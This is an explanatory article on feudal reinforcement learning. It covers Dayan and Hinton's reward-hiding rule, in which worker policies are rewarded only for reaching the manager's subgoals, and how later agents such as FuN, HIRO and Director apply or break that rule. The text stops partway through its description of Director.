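# Workers that never see the task reward in feudal reinforcement learning

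## What are managers, workers and subgoals in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward. Feudal reinforcement learning is a version with two or more levels. An upper policy, the manager, picks a subgoal, and a lower policy, the worker, picks actions to reach it. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, who proposed the scheme in 1992, included an unusual rule that researchers call reward hiding. The worker earns reward for reaching the manager's subgoal and none for success at the overall task.

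### The basic terms, with a delivery robot

Consider a delivery robot on one floor of an office building. The floor is a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with walls, corridors and doors that people sometimes lock. The robot starts at a charging dock and has to fetch a parcel from the mail room and carry it to a particular office. It picks up the parcel by entering the mail room and hands it over by entering the office. With every door open, the shortest complete trip takes 60 moves.

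The *state* is the information about the situation that the agent uses to choose what to do. Here it consists of the robot's cell, the parcel's location, and which doors are open. An *action* is something the agent can do in one time step, such as moving one cell east or waiting. A *reward* is a number the environment returns after an action; the robot receives 1 for handing over the parcel and 0 at every other step.

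The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards scaled down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

For the robot, the only non-zero term in this sum is the reward for the delivery. The scaling factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the *discount*. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the shorter route is worth more. At the same discount, a reward of 1 after the robot's 60 moves is worth about 0.55.

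A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each state. For example, one line of a policy could be "in the west corridor without the parcel, go north". A *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a particular policy from there on. Under the policy that takes the shortest route, the dock has a value of about 0.55, and the cell just outside the right office has a value close to 1 when the agent is carrying the parcel. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected return, often with the help of an estimated value function.

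### Why distant rewards are hard to learn from

The robot's reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere. At the start of training, the robot can't tell a good move from a bad one, so it wanders at random, which covers ground slowly. In a straight corridor, a robot that steps forwards or backwards at random needs on average about n² steps to get n cells away from the closed end, or about 900 steps for 30 cells. Even if the robot reaches the right office, it gets no reward unless it has already passed through the mail room.

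Once a delivery has finally happened, the agent still has to work out which of the earlier moves led to it. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves that estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. Murphy traces this on a line of three cells with a reward of 1 just past the last cell, a discount of 0.9, and all estimates at zero to begin with. The first episode (one run from start to finish) raises only the estimate for the final move, to 1. The second episode raises the estimate for the move before it to 0.9, and the third raises the one before that to 0.81. Value spreads backwards by one cell per episode. At that rate the robot would need about 60 successful deliveries before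 the estimate at the dock left zero. Updates that look several steps ahead speed this up, though they do nothing to bring about the first delivery.

Distance also makes the policy itself harder to learn. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) points out that even an agent with perfect value estimates has to learn a mapping from states to best actions, and this mapping can become more complex as the task gets longer. It recommends splitting the policy into levels because each level is often much simpler than one policy for the whole task.

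If a manager sets the robot a new subgoal every ten moves, the 60-move trip becomes six decisions for the manager, and the worker never has to look more than ten moves ahead. More generally, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that hundreds of elementary steps may shrink to a handful of high-level decisions. They also expect better exploration, since an agent that commits to a destination for a while travels further than one that chooses again at each step.

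Hierarchy also has drawbacks. The manager makes fewer decisions than the worker but has far more options each time, up to 400 cells compared with the worker's five actions. Klissarov and colleagues warn that a hierarchy that fits the problem badly can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour, and that finding a good hierarchy can take more data than solving the task without one. Murphy writes that each level of a feudal agent learns from its own local goals, so the combined behaviour may fall short of what a single policy trained on the whole task could achieve.

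### One full cycle

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the HIRO agent, describes the cycle in a way that is easy to follow on the grid. Suppose the robot is at column 2, row 3. The manager reads the state and issues the subgoal (+4, 0), meaning four cells further east. The subgoal lasts for c steps, where c is the *goal interval* (some papers write K). In this example, c is ten.

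Now the worker acts. At every step it takes in the current state and the subgoal, chooses a move, and receives a *goal reward*:

r = −‖s + g − s′‖

Here s is the robot's position before the move, g is the subgoal and s′ is the position after the move, so the reward is minus the straight-line distance still to go. A step east leaves three cells to go and earns −3, while a step west leaves five and earns −5. After each move the agent recalculates the subgoal relative to the new position, so that the target cell stays in the same place. After a step east, for example, the subgoal changes from (+4, 0) to (+3, 0). Three more steps east earn −2, −1 and 0. The worker's best option is then to wait on the target cell, earning 0 per step, until the ten steps are up.

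At that point the manager adds up the *task reward* from the ten steps, treats the sum as the result of its choice, and sets the next subgoal. The sum is 0 unless a delivery took place. Papers usually call the task reward extrinsic, and the goal reward intrinsic or a pseudo-reward.

| | Manager | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | the state | the state and the subgoal |
| Chooses | a subgoal | an action |
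| How often | every c steps | every step |
| Learns from | the task reward, summed over c steps | the goal reward at each step |
| Record kept for training | state, subgoal, summed task reward, state c steps later | state, subgoal, action, goal reward, next state, next subgoal |

The goal reward measures something different from the task reward, and it also arrives sooner. Nachum and colleagues stress that their worker gets a usable signal immediately, before it can reach any subgoal and before the task reward is useful. For example, a robot can start learning how to get to column 6 in its first hour, even if it has never delivered a parcel.

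Researchers still build agents this way. In *S3* (2026), the manager sets a subgoal every c steps, and the worker's reward depends on how close it gets to that subgoal. The manager learns from the task reward plus a bonus specific to S3. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same division and trains the upper policy on the task reward accumulated over K steps.

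Some designers, however, make this division differently. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026) describes a dispatch system in which the manager indicates whether a drone or a ground carrier should take an order, and the worker matches the order to a particular vehicle. The worker earns a bonus if its match agrees with the manager's choice and a penalty if it does not, but it also receives a reward shared across the whole system. The stated purpose of the shared reward is to make the worker optimize for the final result, which reward hiding forbids.

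### One policy for many subgoals

A manager needs a worker that can reach many cells, but training a separate policy for each of 400 cells would be wasteful. Workers therefore usually have a *goal-conditioned policy*, a single policy that takes the subgoal g as an input along with the state s, so π(s) becomes π(s, g). The same robot in the same corridor goes east when the subgoal is the mail room and west when it is the dock.

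Each goal g has its own reward function, and the value estimates also take the goal as an input, so Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a, g). The simplest reward function gives a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. The distance formula above is a denser alternative. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) uses a maze in which every position can serve as a goal, and notes that the agent can generalise across goals if their representation is well constructed. Practice at reaching column 6 of the robot's floor should then make column 7 easier to reach.

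A subgoal of this kind specifies a condition to bring about, so it cannot describe useful behaviour that has no end state. Murphy gives the example of driving in a circle. The advantage of such subgoals is that the worker does not depend on any one task. If the parcels start going to a different office, the manager has to learn new subgoals, but a worker that can already reach any open cell needs no retraining.

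### Learning from stored experience

Reinforcement learning methods also differ in whose behaviour they can learn from. An *on-policy* method learns only from actions that the current policy chose. An *off-policy* method can learn from actions from any source, such as an older version of the policy or a person controlling the robot. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the next action with the highest estimated value, regardless of what the robot did next.

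Off-policy methods can therefore keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps from which the agent draws random batches to train on. The agent can then train on one trip down the corridor many times. Murphy adds that the steps in a random batch are less alike than consecutive steps, which makes neural network training more stable.

Goal-conditioned policies can also learn from failed attempts stored in the buffer. Suppose the robot set off for the mail room and ended up at the photocopier. Because the goal reward is a known formula, the agent can replace "mail room" with "photocopier" in the stored record, recompute the reward, and learn from the trip as a success. This is called *relabelling*, and *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) is its best-known early statement.

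The manager's records become outdated as the worker learns, while the worker's own records stay accurate. A worker's record holds a move and its immediate result, and on a fixed floor plan a step east from a given cell always leads to the same place. A manager's record holds a subgoal and the worker's position ten steps later, which depended on how good the worker was at the time. If the worker got stuck in the corridor early in training, the buffer still shows "mail room" as a subgoal that leads nowhere, even after the worker has learned the way. Nachum and colleagues identify this constant change in the lower policy as a difficulty specific to hierarchical agents.

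### Where the reason for a subgoal is held

Under reward hiding, the worker's reward depends on the subgoal and on how near the robot is to it. The reason that subgoal was a good choice is contained in the manager's estimates of future task reward. The worker may well observe the parcel and the doors, since both levels receive the state in Nachum and colleagues' design, but it gets no reward for what happens to the parcel.

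As long as the manager chooses well, this makes no difference, because a worker that reaches each subgoal in turn also delivers the parcel. But a half-trained manager may send the robot to a storeroom unrelated to the delivery, or to a cell behind a locked door. Or it may choose the mail room for a good reason, but someone takes the parcel away while the robot is still in the corridor. Going to the mail room then no longer helps the delivery, but the worker is still rewarded for getting there.

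## Why did the first feudal system hide the task reward from its workers?

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) hid the task reward so that a worker could learn to carry out commands before its manager had learned which commands were worth giving. They modelled the system on a feudal fiefdom, which they regarded as one extreme among models of control. Each manager has complete power to set tasks for the level below and to reward or punish it, but must itself satisfy the level above. There can be many levels, so a policy in the middle is both a worker and a manager, and only the lowest level moves the agent.

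A manager in such a hierarchy could direct the work either by choosing among several workers or by giving one worker different tasks. Satinder Singh had already studied how a manager chooses among workers. Dayan and Hinton studied how a manager sets tasks, with only one worker active at each level.

### Paying for obedience

Under reward hiding, a worker is rewarded for reaching its subgoal, whether or not that helps its manager. Suppose the delivery robot's manager needs the parcel but sends the worker to the photocopier by mistake. If the worker takes a wrong turn and ends up in the mail room, the manager achieves its goal of getting the parcel, but the worker receives nothing because it missed its subgoal. If the worker does reach the photocopier, it receives its full reward, even though the trip did nothing to get the parcel.

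At the start of training, the manager has no task rewards to learn from, so its subgoals are close to random. A worker rewarded for reaching those subgoals still learns something from every attempt. Dayan and Hinton expected lower levels to become quite competent this way even if the system had never reached its top-level goal. Rewarding a worker that missed its subgoal but happened to complete the task would also undermine the manager, because the worker would learn that disobedience is sometimes rewarded.

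The worker needs no built-in interpretation of its commands. At first, a command such as "north" is an arbitrary input. The worker tries different actions and learns which ones earn reward when that input is present. After training, the command's meaning is the effect it has on the worker's actions.

Dayan returned to the idea much later, in a system where several workers act at once. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019), again only the top manager receives the task reward. In one experiment, a "speaker" can see which of 12 landmarks is the target but can't move, while a "listener" can move but doesn't know the target. The speaker was the manager, and its message determined which landmark the listener was rewarded for approaching.

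Ahilan and Dayan also trained the listener for 10,000 episodes before the speaker began to learn. They expected an untrained speaker to pick landmarks about equally often, so about eleven in twelve of its commands would name the wrong one. The listener's reward still rose during this period. Once the speaker started learning, it came to name the right landmark every time, and the pair did much better than agents that shared the task reward. The comparison is not quite even, because Ahilan and Dayan had specified in the listener's reward which message stood for which landmark, while the agents with a shared reward had to work out a code for themselves.

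### Hiding information is a separate rule

Dayan and Hinton's other principle, information hiding, limits what each level knows. A worker knows its own command but not the task its manager received from above. A manager doesn't know what choices the worker made in carrying out the command, but it does need to know whether the worker carried it out and roughly what the cost was. A manager also sees the world only as finely as its own commands require. If it can only send the robot from one wing of the building to another, it needs to know which wing the robot is in, but not the exact cell.

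A designer can adopt either principle without the other. The HIRO agent described earlier, for example, hides the task reward from its worker but shows its manager the detailed state. A designer could also tell a worker the whole plan and still reward it only for its own part. The principles also differ in purpose, since reward hiding lets workers learn from commands that turn out to be mistaken, while information hiding keeps each level's learning problem small.

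### A maze with a manager for every region

Dayan and Hinton tried the scheme on a maze where the agent has to find a goal at an unknown location. They divided the maze into quarters, kept dividing each quarter the same way down to single cells, and gave each region its own manager. The maze they illustrate has 8 by 8 cells and a U-shaped barrier.

| Region | Managers in the 8 by 8 maze | Commands received | Position of the agent, as the manager sees it | Commands given |
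|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole maze | 1 | * | one of four quarters | N, S, E, W, * |
| Quarter | 4 | N, S, E, W, * | one of four blocks | N, S, E, W, * |
| Block of 2 by 2 cells | 16 | N, S, E, W, * | one of four cells | N, S, E, W |

The letters are orders to move to the neighbouring region in that direction. The star is an order to stay in the current region and search it for the goal. The manager of the whole maze always has the star as its command, since its job is to find the goal in the maze. Managers of the smallest blocks can't give a star, because there is nothing to search inside a single cell.

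Suppose the agent is in the north-west quarter and the goal is in the south-west. The top manager orders S, and the manager of the north-west quarter earns its reward if the agent crosses the quarter's southern border. That manager may first order E to get the agent around a wall, and the manager of the current block then chooses single steps that lead east. Control returns to the top manager only when the agent enters a different quarter, so a command has no fixed duration. Once the agent is in the south-west quarter, the right command is the star.

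Each manager keeps Q-values of the form Q(x, u, a), where x is the agent's position at the next finer level, u is the command the manager has received, and a is a command it might give. These values estimate the remaining path length. The north-west quarter's manager, for example, has separate sets of values for leaving to the south, leaving to the east, and finding a goal inside the quarter. This is an early form of the goal-conditioned policy, with a table instead of a neural network.

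Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that the division into quarters was fairly arbitrary. Each region had to be in one piece, though, because a command like "north" would have been of little use to a manager whose region consisted of scattered cells.

### Which experience a manager learns from

When the agent crosses from one region into another, the manager that ordered the move updates its Q-value with the length of the path, but only if the levels below carried out its order. Suppose the top manager orders S and the quarter's manager, still untrained, lets the agent drift east into the next quarter. The quarter's manager earns no reward, and the top manager does not change its Q-value for S.

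Without this rule, the top manager might learn to avoid a good command because its worker was inexperienced. Nachum and colleagues later met the same difficulty in the replay buffer. Dayan and Hinton discarded the misleading experience, which left their system less to learn from. As they expected, the system at first learned entirely from the bottom up, since the upper levels had nothing to learn from until the lower levels obeyed. Later the upper levels learned quickly, because a coarse map has few states, and their better commands then helped the levels below.

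More recently, Carvalho, Melo and Santos (2023) proved in *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies* that a manager can also learn without discarding anything if the worker's policy converges. The manager's Q-learning then converges too, provided the manager keeps trying every subgoal in every state. The paper treats the worker's problem as fixed, while the manager's problem changes whenever the worker's policy does. It also recommends a worker reward that ignores the manager's long-term plan, but its formal definition allows other rewards, so the proof does not depend on reward hiding.

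*Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) proves convergence for two levels that learn at the same time and affect each other. The main condition is that the manager's learning steps shrink toward zero relative to the worker's, so the worker can adapt to the manager's current behaviour before it changes much. In the experiments, speeding up the manager made the whole agent learn faster up to a point, but a manager that learned too fast kept the agent from reaching the best policy.

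The 1992 system also has a problem with impossible commands. A well-trained worker ordered to search a quarter that does not contain the goal would search indefinitely and never return control to its manager. One version of Dayan and Hinton's paper calls for a time-out in such cases, but the published proceedings omit that sentence. Neither version gives the length of the time-out or explains what the manager learns from it. Later researchers developed more elaborate fixes.

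### The test against ordinary Q-learning

Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal system with flat Q-learning, which has no hierarchy, in a 32-by-32-cell maze. They measured how many steps the agent needed to reach the goal, averaged over all possible test locations, at intervals over 500 rounds of learning.

The feudal system was slower than flat Q-learning at first. It wasted many moves that didn't carry out the command from above, and the managers still had to learn not to order impossible moves or searches in the wrong regions. But it eventually learned to reach the goal much more quickly than flat Q-learning. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to better exploration, because once an upper level favours a distant part of the maze, it can send the agent straight there without searching in detail along the way. In mazes of different sizes, they found that the feudal system overtook flat Q-learning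 after fewer rounds when the task was more complex.

They then moved the goal. This is hard for flat Q-learning, because all its estimates refer to the distance to the old location. In the feudal system, the values for leaving a quarter to the south stay correct wherever the goal is, because the worker was never rewarded for finding the goal while it had orders to go south. The upper levels' choices and the values for searching in particular regions did become wrong. The results followed the same pattern as before. The system was slow to stop searching the old location but then explored efficiently.

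Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to tune the learning parameters and that readers should interpret the results with care. Better settings might have helped either method, so the size of the advantage means little. The agent also learned some wrong moves next to the barrier, and from one cell it tended to go north when going south would have been better. Dayan and Hinton trace errors of this kind to how they divided the maze, since a route that crosses fewer regions can take more steps.

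Manenti and Iannelli ran a similar test on a small grid with several rooms. They trained a feudal agent on one goal, moved the goal to a different room, and trained the agent again. During the second training, the worker used what it had already learned and only the manager explored. This agent settled after about 6,816 episodes, 21% fewer than the roughly 8,620 needed by a feudal agent that started from scratch, and it collected more reward. The result supports the claim that a worker's skills carry over to a new goal. Both agents were feudal, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hierarchy adapts to a moved goal faster than flat Q-learning does.

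### The costs Dayan and Hinton concede

The worker has to learn every subtask its manager sets, useful or not. Dayan and Hinton's agent learned how to travel between quarters that were not on the way to the goal, and most of this kind of knowledge is wasted if the goal never moves. If each manager keeps one value for every combination of position, command received and command given, the 32 by 32 maze requires about 28,900 values, while flat Q-learning needs 4,096 (four moves in each of 1,024 cells). Dayan and Hinton accept that learning every subtask can be very inefficient for some tasks, and they recommend the approach mainly for environments in which the task changes.

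Hiding information also has a drawback, because a worker that knew its manager's own task could sometimes do better by bypassing the manager. For example, a block's manager may have orders to go east when the goal is one step to the west. If it knew that the quarter's manager was looking for the goal, it could step west and finish the job. But the same argument applies at every level, and a worker that knew all the commands above it would face a problem as large as the original one. Hiding this information is what keeps each manager's table small, at most 100 values in the count above.

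Dayan and Hinton's more serious concern is that the upper levels may not be *Markovian*. A problem is Markovian if the current state and chosen action contain everything relevant to what happens next. The top manager observes only which quarter the agent is in. If a wall runs through the quarter, the agent may be three steps from the southern border or may have to go all the way around the wall to reach it. Both situations look the same to the manager, but the same command has very different results in each. Dayan and Hinton write that this can make the problem insoluble, and suggest combining their system with a method by Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson that detects such cases and divides the space more finely there. The convergence proofs by Carvalho and colleagues and by Manenti and Iannelli do not remove this concern, because in both the manager observes the full state.

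### Jameson's pole-balancing system

The maze test compares a system with a hierarchy to one without. Dayan and Hinton never tested a hierarchy whose workers received the task reward, so their results can't show how much hiding the reward contributed. Better early evidence comes from John Jameson, who was working independently on a two-level system. Dayan and Hinton cite his work as a 1992 submission, but the manuscript is dated March 1990.

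Jameson's *Reinforcement Control with Hierarchical Backpropagated Adaptive Critics* used the cart-pole problem, in which a controller pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright and the cart near the middle of its track. The pole needs a correction 50 times a second, but the cart drifts slowly. The worker controlled the force on the cart. Every 40 steps, the manager sent the worker a "plan", a target angle for the pole. The worker's score depended on the squared difference between the plan and the actual angle, and only the manager received the score for the whole task.

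With this arrangement, nine out of ten runs succeeded, compared with six out of thirty for a single-level controller of the same type. The hierarchy had more help from its designer, since Jameson chose the pole's angle as the subgoal himself and trained the two levels in four separate phases. He acknowledges that the improved reliability required more user interaction.

Jameson then replaced the worker's reward for following the plan with the same task reward the manager received. Given enough time, the worker generally learned to ignore the plans. They had no bearing on its reward, so it treated them as disturbances to cancel out. He tried to restore the manager's influence by adding a training term that forced the worker's predictions of reward to depend on the plan. The worker then responded to the plans, but not always in ways that helped the manager, and only five of fifteen runs solved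 the task.

Jameson's result gives a practical reason to reward a worker for obeying its manager, because a worker that receives only the task reward has no incentive to obey. The result doesn't show what happens when a worker receives both the task reward and a reward for obeying. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) later adopted this arrangement, calling it a "softer approach".

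## Which later agents really hide the task reward?

HIRO (2018) and Director (2022) follow Dayan and Hinton's rule that the worker gets no task reward. FeUdal Networks (FuN, 2017), named after their 1992 scheme, breaks the rule because its standard worker receives the task reward as well as the goal reward. Multi² (2026), a language-model agent, hides the task description from its worker but rewards the worker for progress on the task in one test environment.

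### Three channels from the task to the worker

Reward hiding restricts only the reward a worker receives. In a neural-network agent, the task can also influence the worker through its inputs and through features it shares with the rest of the agent. A designer can block one of these influences without blocking the others.

The *reward channel* is open if the task reward is any part of what the worker learns to maximise. If the delivery robot's worker received even a small bonus for handing over the parcel, it could learn to abandon its subgoal when it passed the right office.

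The *input channel* is open if the worker's observations reveal the task. The robot's worker might receive the address on the parcel, or the task reward from the previous step. If the reward channel is closed, the worker earns no reward for delivering to that address. Its network may still depend on the address, so a worker trained with only one address could perform worse when given a new one.

The *feature channel* is less obvious. A neural network turns raw observations, such as camera pixels, into a smaller set of numbers called features, which several parts of an agent often share. If the task reward helps train these features, they tend to keep details that matter for the task and may lose others. The robot's features might clearly identify the mail-room door but fail to distinguish the photocopier from a filing cabinet. The worker would then be better at reaching mail rooms than photocopiers,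 even though it was never rewarded for a delivery. The 1992 system had no such channel because every manager kept its own table.

Subgoals carry information about the task too, because the manager chooses them to obtain task reward. Feudal agents are supposed to work this way, so this is not a leak. But the worker's job can still be very close to the task itself, as some of Director's subgoals show.

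### FuN's worker earns both rewards

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* describes FuN, an agent that learns Atari games and 3D mazes from images. At each step, a perceptual module turns the image into 256 features, which the manager and the worker both receive. The manager converts them into its own state, s_t, and uses a network with memory to produce the subgoal g_t, an arrow of length 1 in the space of these states. This subgoal specifies only a direction of change, unlike HIRO's, which specifies a place to reach. The paper argues that a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction, such as swimming up for air in the submarine game Seaquest, can also be useful in many situations.

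The manager produces a new direction at every step, and c, which is ten in the experiments, determines how far ahead each direction looks. The worker responds to the sum of the latest directions, so its instructions change gradually. Its own network produces a table U_t with a row of 16 numbers for each action, and a linear map condenses the summed directions into another 16 numbers, w_t. The action probabilities are

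π_t = softmax(U_t w_t),

where softmax converts a list of scores into probabilities.

The linear map has no constant term, so the worker can't replace the manager's directions with a fixed instruction. This prevents it from ignoring them completely, as Jameson's worker did. It could still respond in ways that don't help the manager, so the incentive to follow the directions has to come from the goal reward.

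### How FuN's manager and worker learn

FuN's manager learns from the task reward alone. The rule for updating its subgoal is

∇g_t = (R_t − V_t) ∇_θ d_cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t(θ)).

R_t is the return from the task, V_t is the return the manager expected, and θ denotes the manager's weights. d_cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The update turns the subgoal towards the direction the agent moved over the next c steps if the return is higher than expected, and away from that direction if it is lower.

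Suppose the manager's direction was north, but the robot drifted east and found the parcel unusually soon. The update then shifts the manager's direction towards east. Dayan and Hinton's managers, by contrast, learned nothing from a command that the level below failed to carry out.

The update follows from an assumption about the worker. If the probability of each direction of travel is proportional to exp(d_cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t)), its logarithm is the cosine similarity plus a constant. The standard policy gradient, which multiplies R_t − V_t by the gradient of that logarithm, then becomes the rule above. The assumption is only reasonable if the worker roughly follows its directions, so the manager's learning depends on the worker's goal reward:

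r_t^I = (1/c) Σ d_cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), summed over i = 1 to c.

The goal reward compares the agent's movement since each of the last c steps with the direction the manager gave at that step. On the robot's floor, for example, c might be 2 and both directions east. If the robot goes north and then east, its movement over the last step is east and scores 1. Its movement over both steps is north-east and scores 0.71, so the goal reward is the average, about 0.85. The real calculation uses the manager's learned state space, where directions needn't correspond to directions on a map.

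The goal reward is only part of what the worker maximises. Its full objective is

R_t + αR_t^I,

the task return plus α times the goal return. In the experiments, α lies between 0 and 1, while the task return always keeps its full weight. The standard FuN worker is therefore not blind to the task reward.

This changes what the worker should do when the two rewards conflict. Suppose the robot is carrying the parcel and the manager's direction leads past the correct office. Entering the office would raise the worker's task return by 0.3 and lower its goal return by 0.5. With α = 0.4, entering lowers the weighted goal return by only 0.2, so the worker should enter. With α = 0.8, entering lowers it by 0.4, so the worker should continue down the corridor. Under reward hiding, continuing would be better in both cases.

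The worker's discount limits how far ahead it looks for task rewards. In most of the Atari tests this discount is 0.95, so a reward of 1 that is 60 steps away is worth about 0.05 to the worker. It is worth about 0.55 to a manager with a discount of 0.99. The worker therefore has a strong incentive to collect nearby rewards but very little to plan for distant ones, which it reaches mainly by following the manager.

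The task reward can also reach FuN's worker through the other two channels. The manager and worker share a perceptual module, so training on the task return can shape the features both use, even though no training signal passes directly between them. In the 3D tasks, the reward is also part of the observation. One of these tasks is a T-shaped maze with an object at each end, one worth +1 and the other −1. The agent returns to the start after each choice and has to remember which object was worth +1, so it needs to observe the reward.

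*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* also tests a purely feudal version whose worker receives only the goal reward. This version still has the shared perceptual module, and the paper describes no step that prevents the manager's training on the task return from influencing that module.

### What FuN's scores can show about its manager

FuN's best-known result comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with lethal traps and very few rewards. FuN solved the first room in under 200 epochs of a million steps each and later scored up to 2,600 points. A network with memory but no hierarchy needed more than 300 epochs to reach 400 points and stayed at that score until about epoch 900.

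In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that results like this leave the benefit of the upper level in doubt, because the lower level receives the task reward. They also write that FuN showed no clear benefit over a flat network with memory, which seems too harsh. FuN did much better than that network on Montezuma's Revenge, and on Frostbite its best version beat the other agents by a factor of seven. The flat network was better on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. Their first objection is harder to answer, because a worker that earns the task reward could learn part of a game by itself, so a high score doesn't show how much the manager contributed.

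A small experiment on Seaquest gives more direct evidence that the manager has some control. The researchers recorded the manager's directions during play, picked one, and gave it to the worker as a constant input for a whole episode. Depending on the direction, the submarine stayed in different parts of the screen or went up for air, so the worker had not learned to ignore the manager. The test can't show whether the worker would have followed a direction that reduced its task reward.

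### HIRO closes the reward channel

HIRO works as in the delivery example, with subgoals given as changes in the raw state and a goal reward of r = −‖s + g − s′‖. The formula that updates the subgoal after each step is

h(s, g, s′) = s + g − s′.

The worker's reward is therefore minus the length of the updated subgoal.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. HIRO's subgoals cover the position and orientation of the body and the limbs, so the worker earns reward for adopting a posture as well as for reaching a place. The manager can set a subgoal up to 10 units away along each horizontal axis and up to half a unit away in height.

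Only the manager collects the task reward, and no term in the worker's value update refers to it.

HIRO also prevents the task from influencing the worker's value estimates indirectly. Each of the worker's records pairs the next state with the updated version of the same subgoal, even if the manager then chose a different one. Otherwise the worker might learn to move to states where the manager's next subgoal would be easy to reach. The task would then affect the worker's estimate of future reward, because the manager picks that subgoal to earn task reward. FuN's worker has this kind of incentive, because its goal return includes rewards for following later directions.

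In the Ant Push task, a worker that doesn't see the task reward has to follow a subgoal that temporarily lowers it. The ant starts at (0, 0), the target is at (0, 19), and a movable block stands between them. If the ant walks straight ahead, it pushes the block into a position that cuts it off from the target, so it has to go left, walk round the block and push it to the right. The task reward at each step is minus the distance to the target, so it falls from −19 to about −20.6 as the ant walks left to (−8, 0). A worker that also earned the task reward would have an incentive to turn back. HIRO's worker is not penalized for going left if that is its subgoal, but the manager has to learn that the detour leads to higher reward later.

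### HIRO's worker may still see the target

In three of its four tasks, HIRO appears to let the worker observe where the ant has to go, although the worker earns nothing for going there. Nachum and colleagues give both levels the state observation, which includes the target location in the three navigation tasks. In Ant Push and in Ant Fall, where the ant has to push a block into a chasm and cross on top of it, the target never moves, so this input is the same in every episode. In Ant Maze, where the ant has to walk round a U-shaped corridor, training targets can be anywhere in a 24 by 24 square. In the fourth task, Ant Gather, the ant has to collect apples and avoid bombs, and its observations include readings from a depth sensor.

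The task reward cannot reach the worker through shared learned features, because the manager and the worker have separate networks, and subgoals and goal rewards use the raw positions directly.

Even so, the task influences what HIRO's worker becomes good at, because the worker practises the subgoals the manager chooses. Nachum and colleagues removed this influence by training the worker on random subgoals for two million steps, then freezing it and training the manager alone. This hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, and they attribute the drop to the need for specialised movements at different stages of the route. On Ant Gather, where the same kind of movement works throughout, the frozen worker did better than the standard one.

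### What the comparison with FuN measures

Nachum and colleagues compared HIRO with several FuN variants on the four ant tasks. Each figure below is the score of the best policy found within 10 million steps, averaged over ten training runs. For Ant Gather, the score is the number of apples collected minus the number of bombs touched. For the other three tasks, it is the share of attempts in which the ant ended within 5 units of the target.

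| Agent | Ant Gather | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| HIRO with a learned representation, as in FuN | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HIRO with a version of FuN's manager update | 0.41 | 0.0 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| HIRO with FuN's cosine goal reward | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| HIRO with all three changes ("FuN") | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The table doesn't compare HIRO, which hides the task reward, with the original FuN, which doesn't, so HIRO's better results are not clear evidence for hiding the reward. FuN's official code was not available, so Nachum and colleagues rebuilt parts of it inside HIRO. They left out its special memory network because the ant can observe everything it needs. They also replaced the manager's update with a rough equivalent that changes the subgoals in stored experience, a technique related to HIRO's own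 relabelling.

More importantly, Nachum and colleagues don't include the worker's share of the task reward in their list of FuN components, and they describe no variant that adds it, so the comparison doesn't test reward hiding. The second row suggests that the way an agent represents its subgoals matters a lot, because replacing raw positions with learned features removed nearly all success. They attribute this to raw positions giving the worker a useful training signal from the beginning. The original FuN learned from images, which don't directly provide such positions, so the table is weak evidence of how well it worked on its own tasks.

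Nachum and colleagues also adapted option-critic, an agent whose lower policies learn only from the task reward, but couldn't get reasonable results on the ant tasks. They think this was probably mainly because the lower policies had to learn to walk from that reward alone. This fits Jameson's finding that a worker needs some reward of its own. But option-critic also has no explicit subgoals, so its failure doesn't show what would happen if HIRO's worker received the task reward as well as its own.

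### Director hides the reward but shares its features

Director is closer to FuN in that it works from images. Hafner and colleagues point out that HIRO's ant received its own coordinates and the target's, and that during training it got a distance-based reward for targets all over the maze. Director's ant has a first-person camera and sensors for its own body, and it earns task reward only while touching the goal.

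Director starts by learning a *world model*, a set of networks that predict what will happen next. The world model condenses the history of images and actions into a state of 1,024 numbers. A goal autoencoder compresses this state into eight symbols, each with eight possible values, and can expand the symbols back into a state. Every K = 8 steps, the manager chooses one of the roughly 16.8 million combinations of symbols, and the autoencoder expands it into the subgoal g. The worker receives the current state and g and chooses the actions.

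The worker's goal reward, which Hafner and colleagues call max-cosine, is

r = (g/m) · (s′/m), where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖s′‖.

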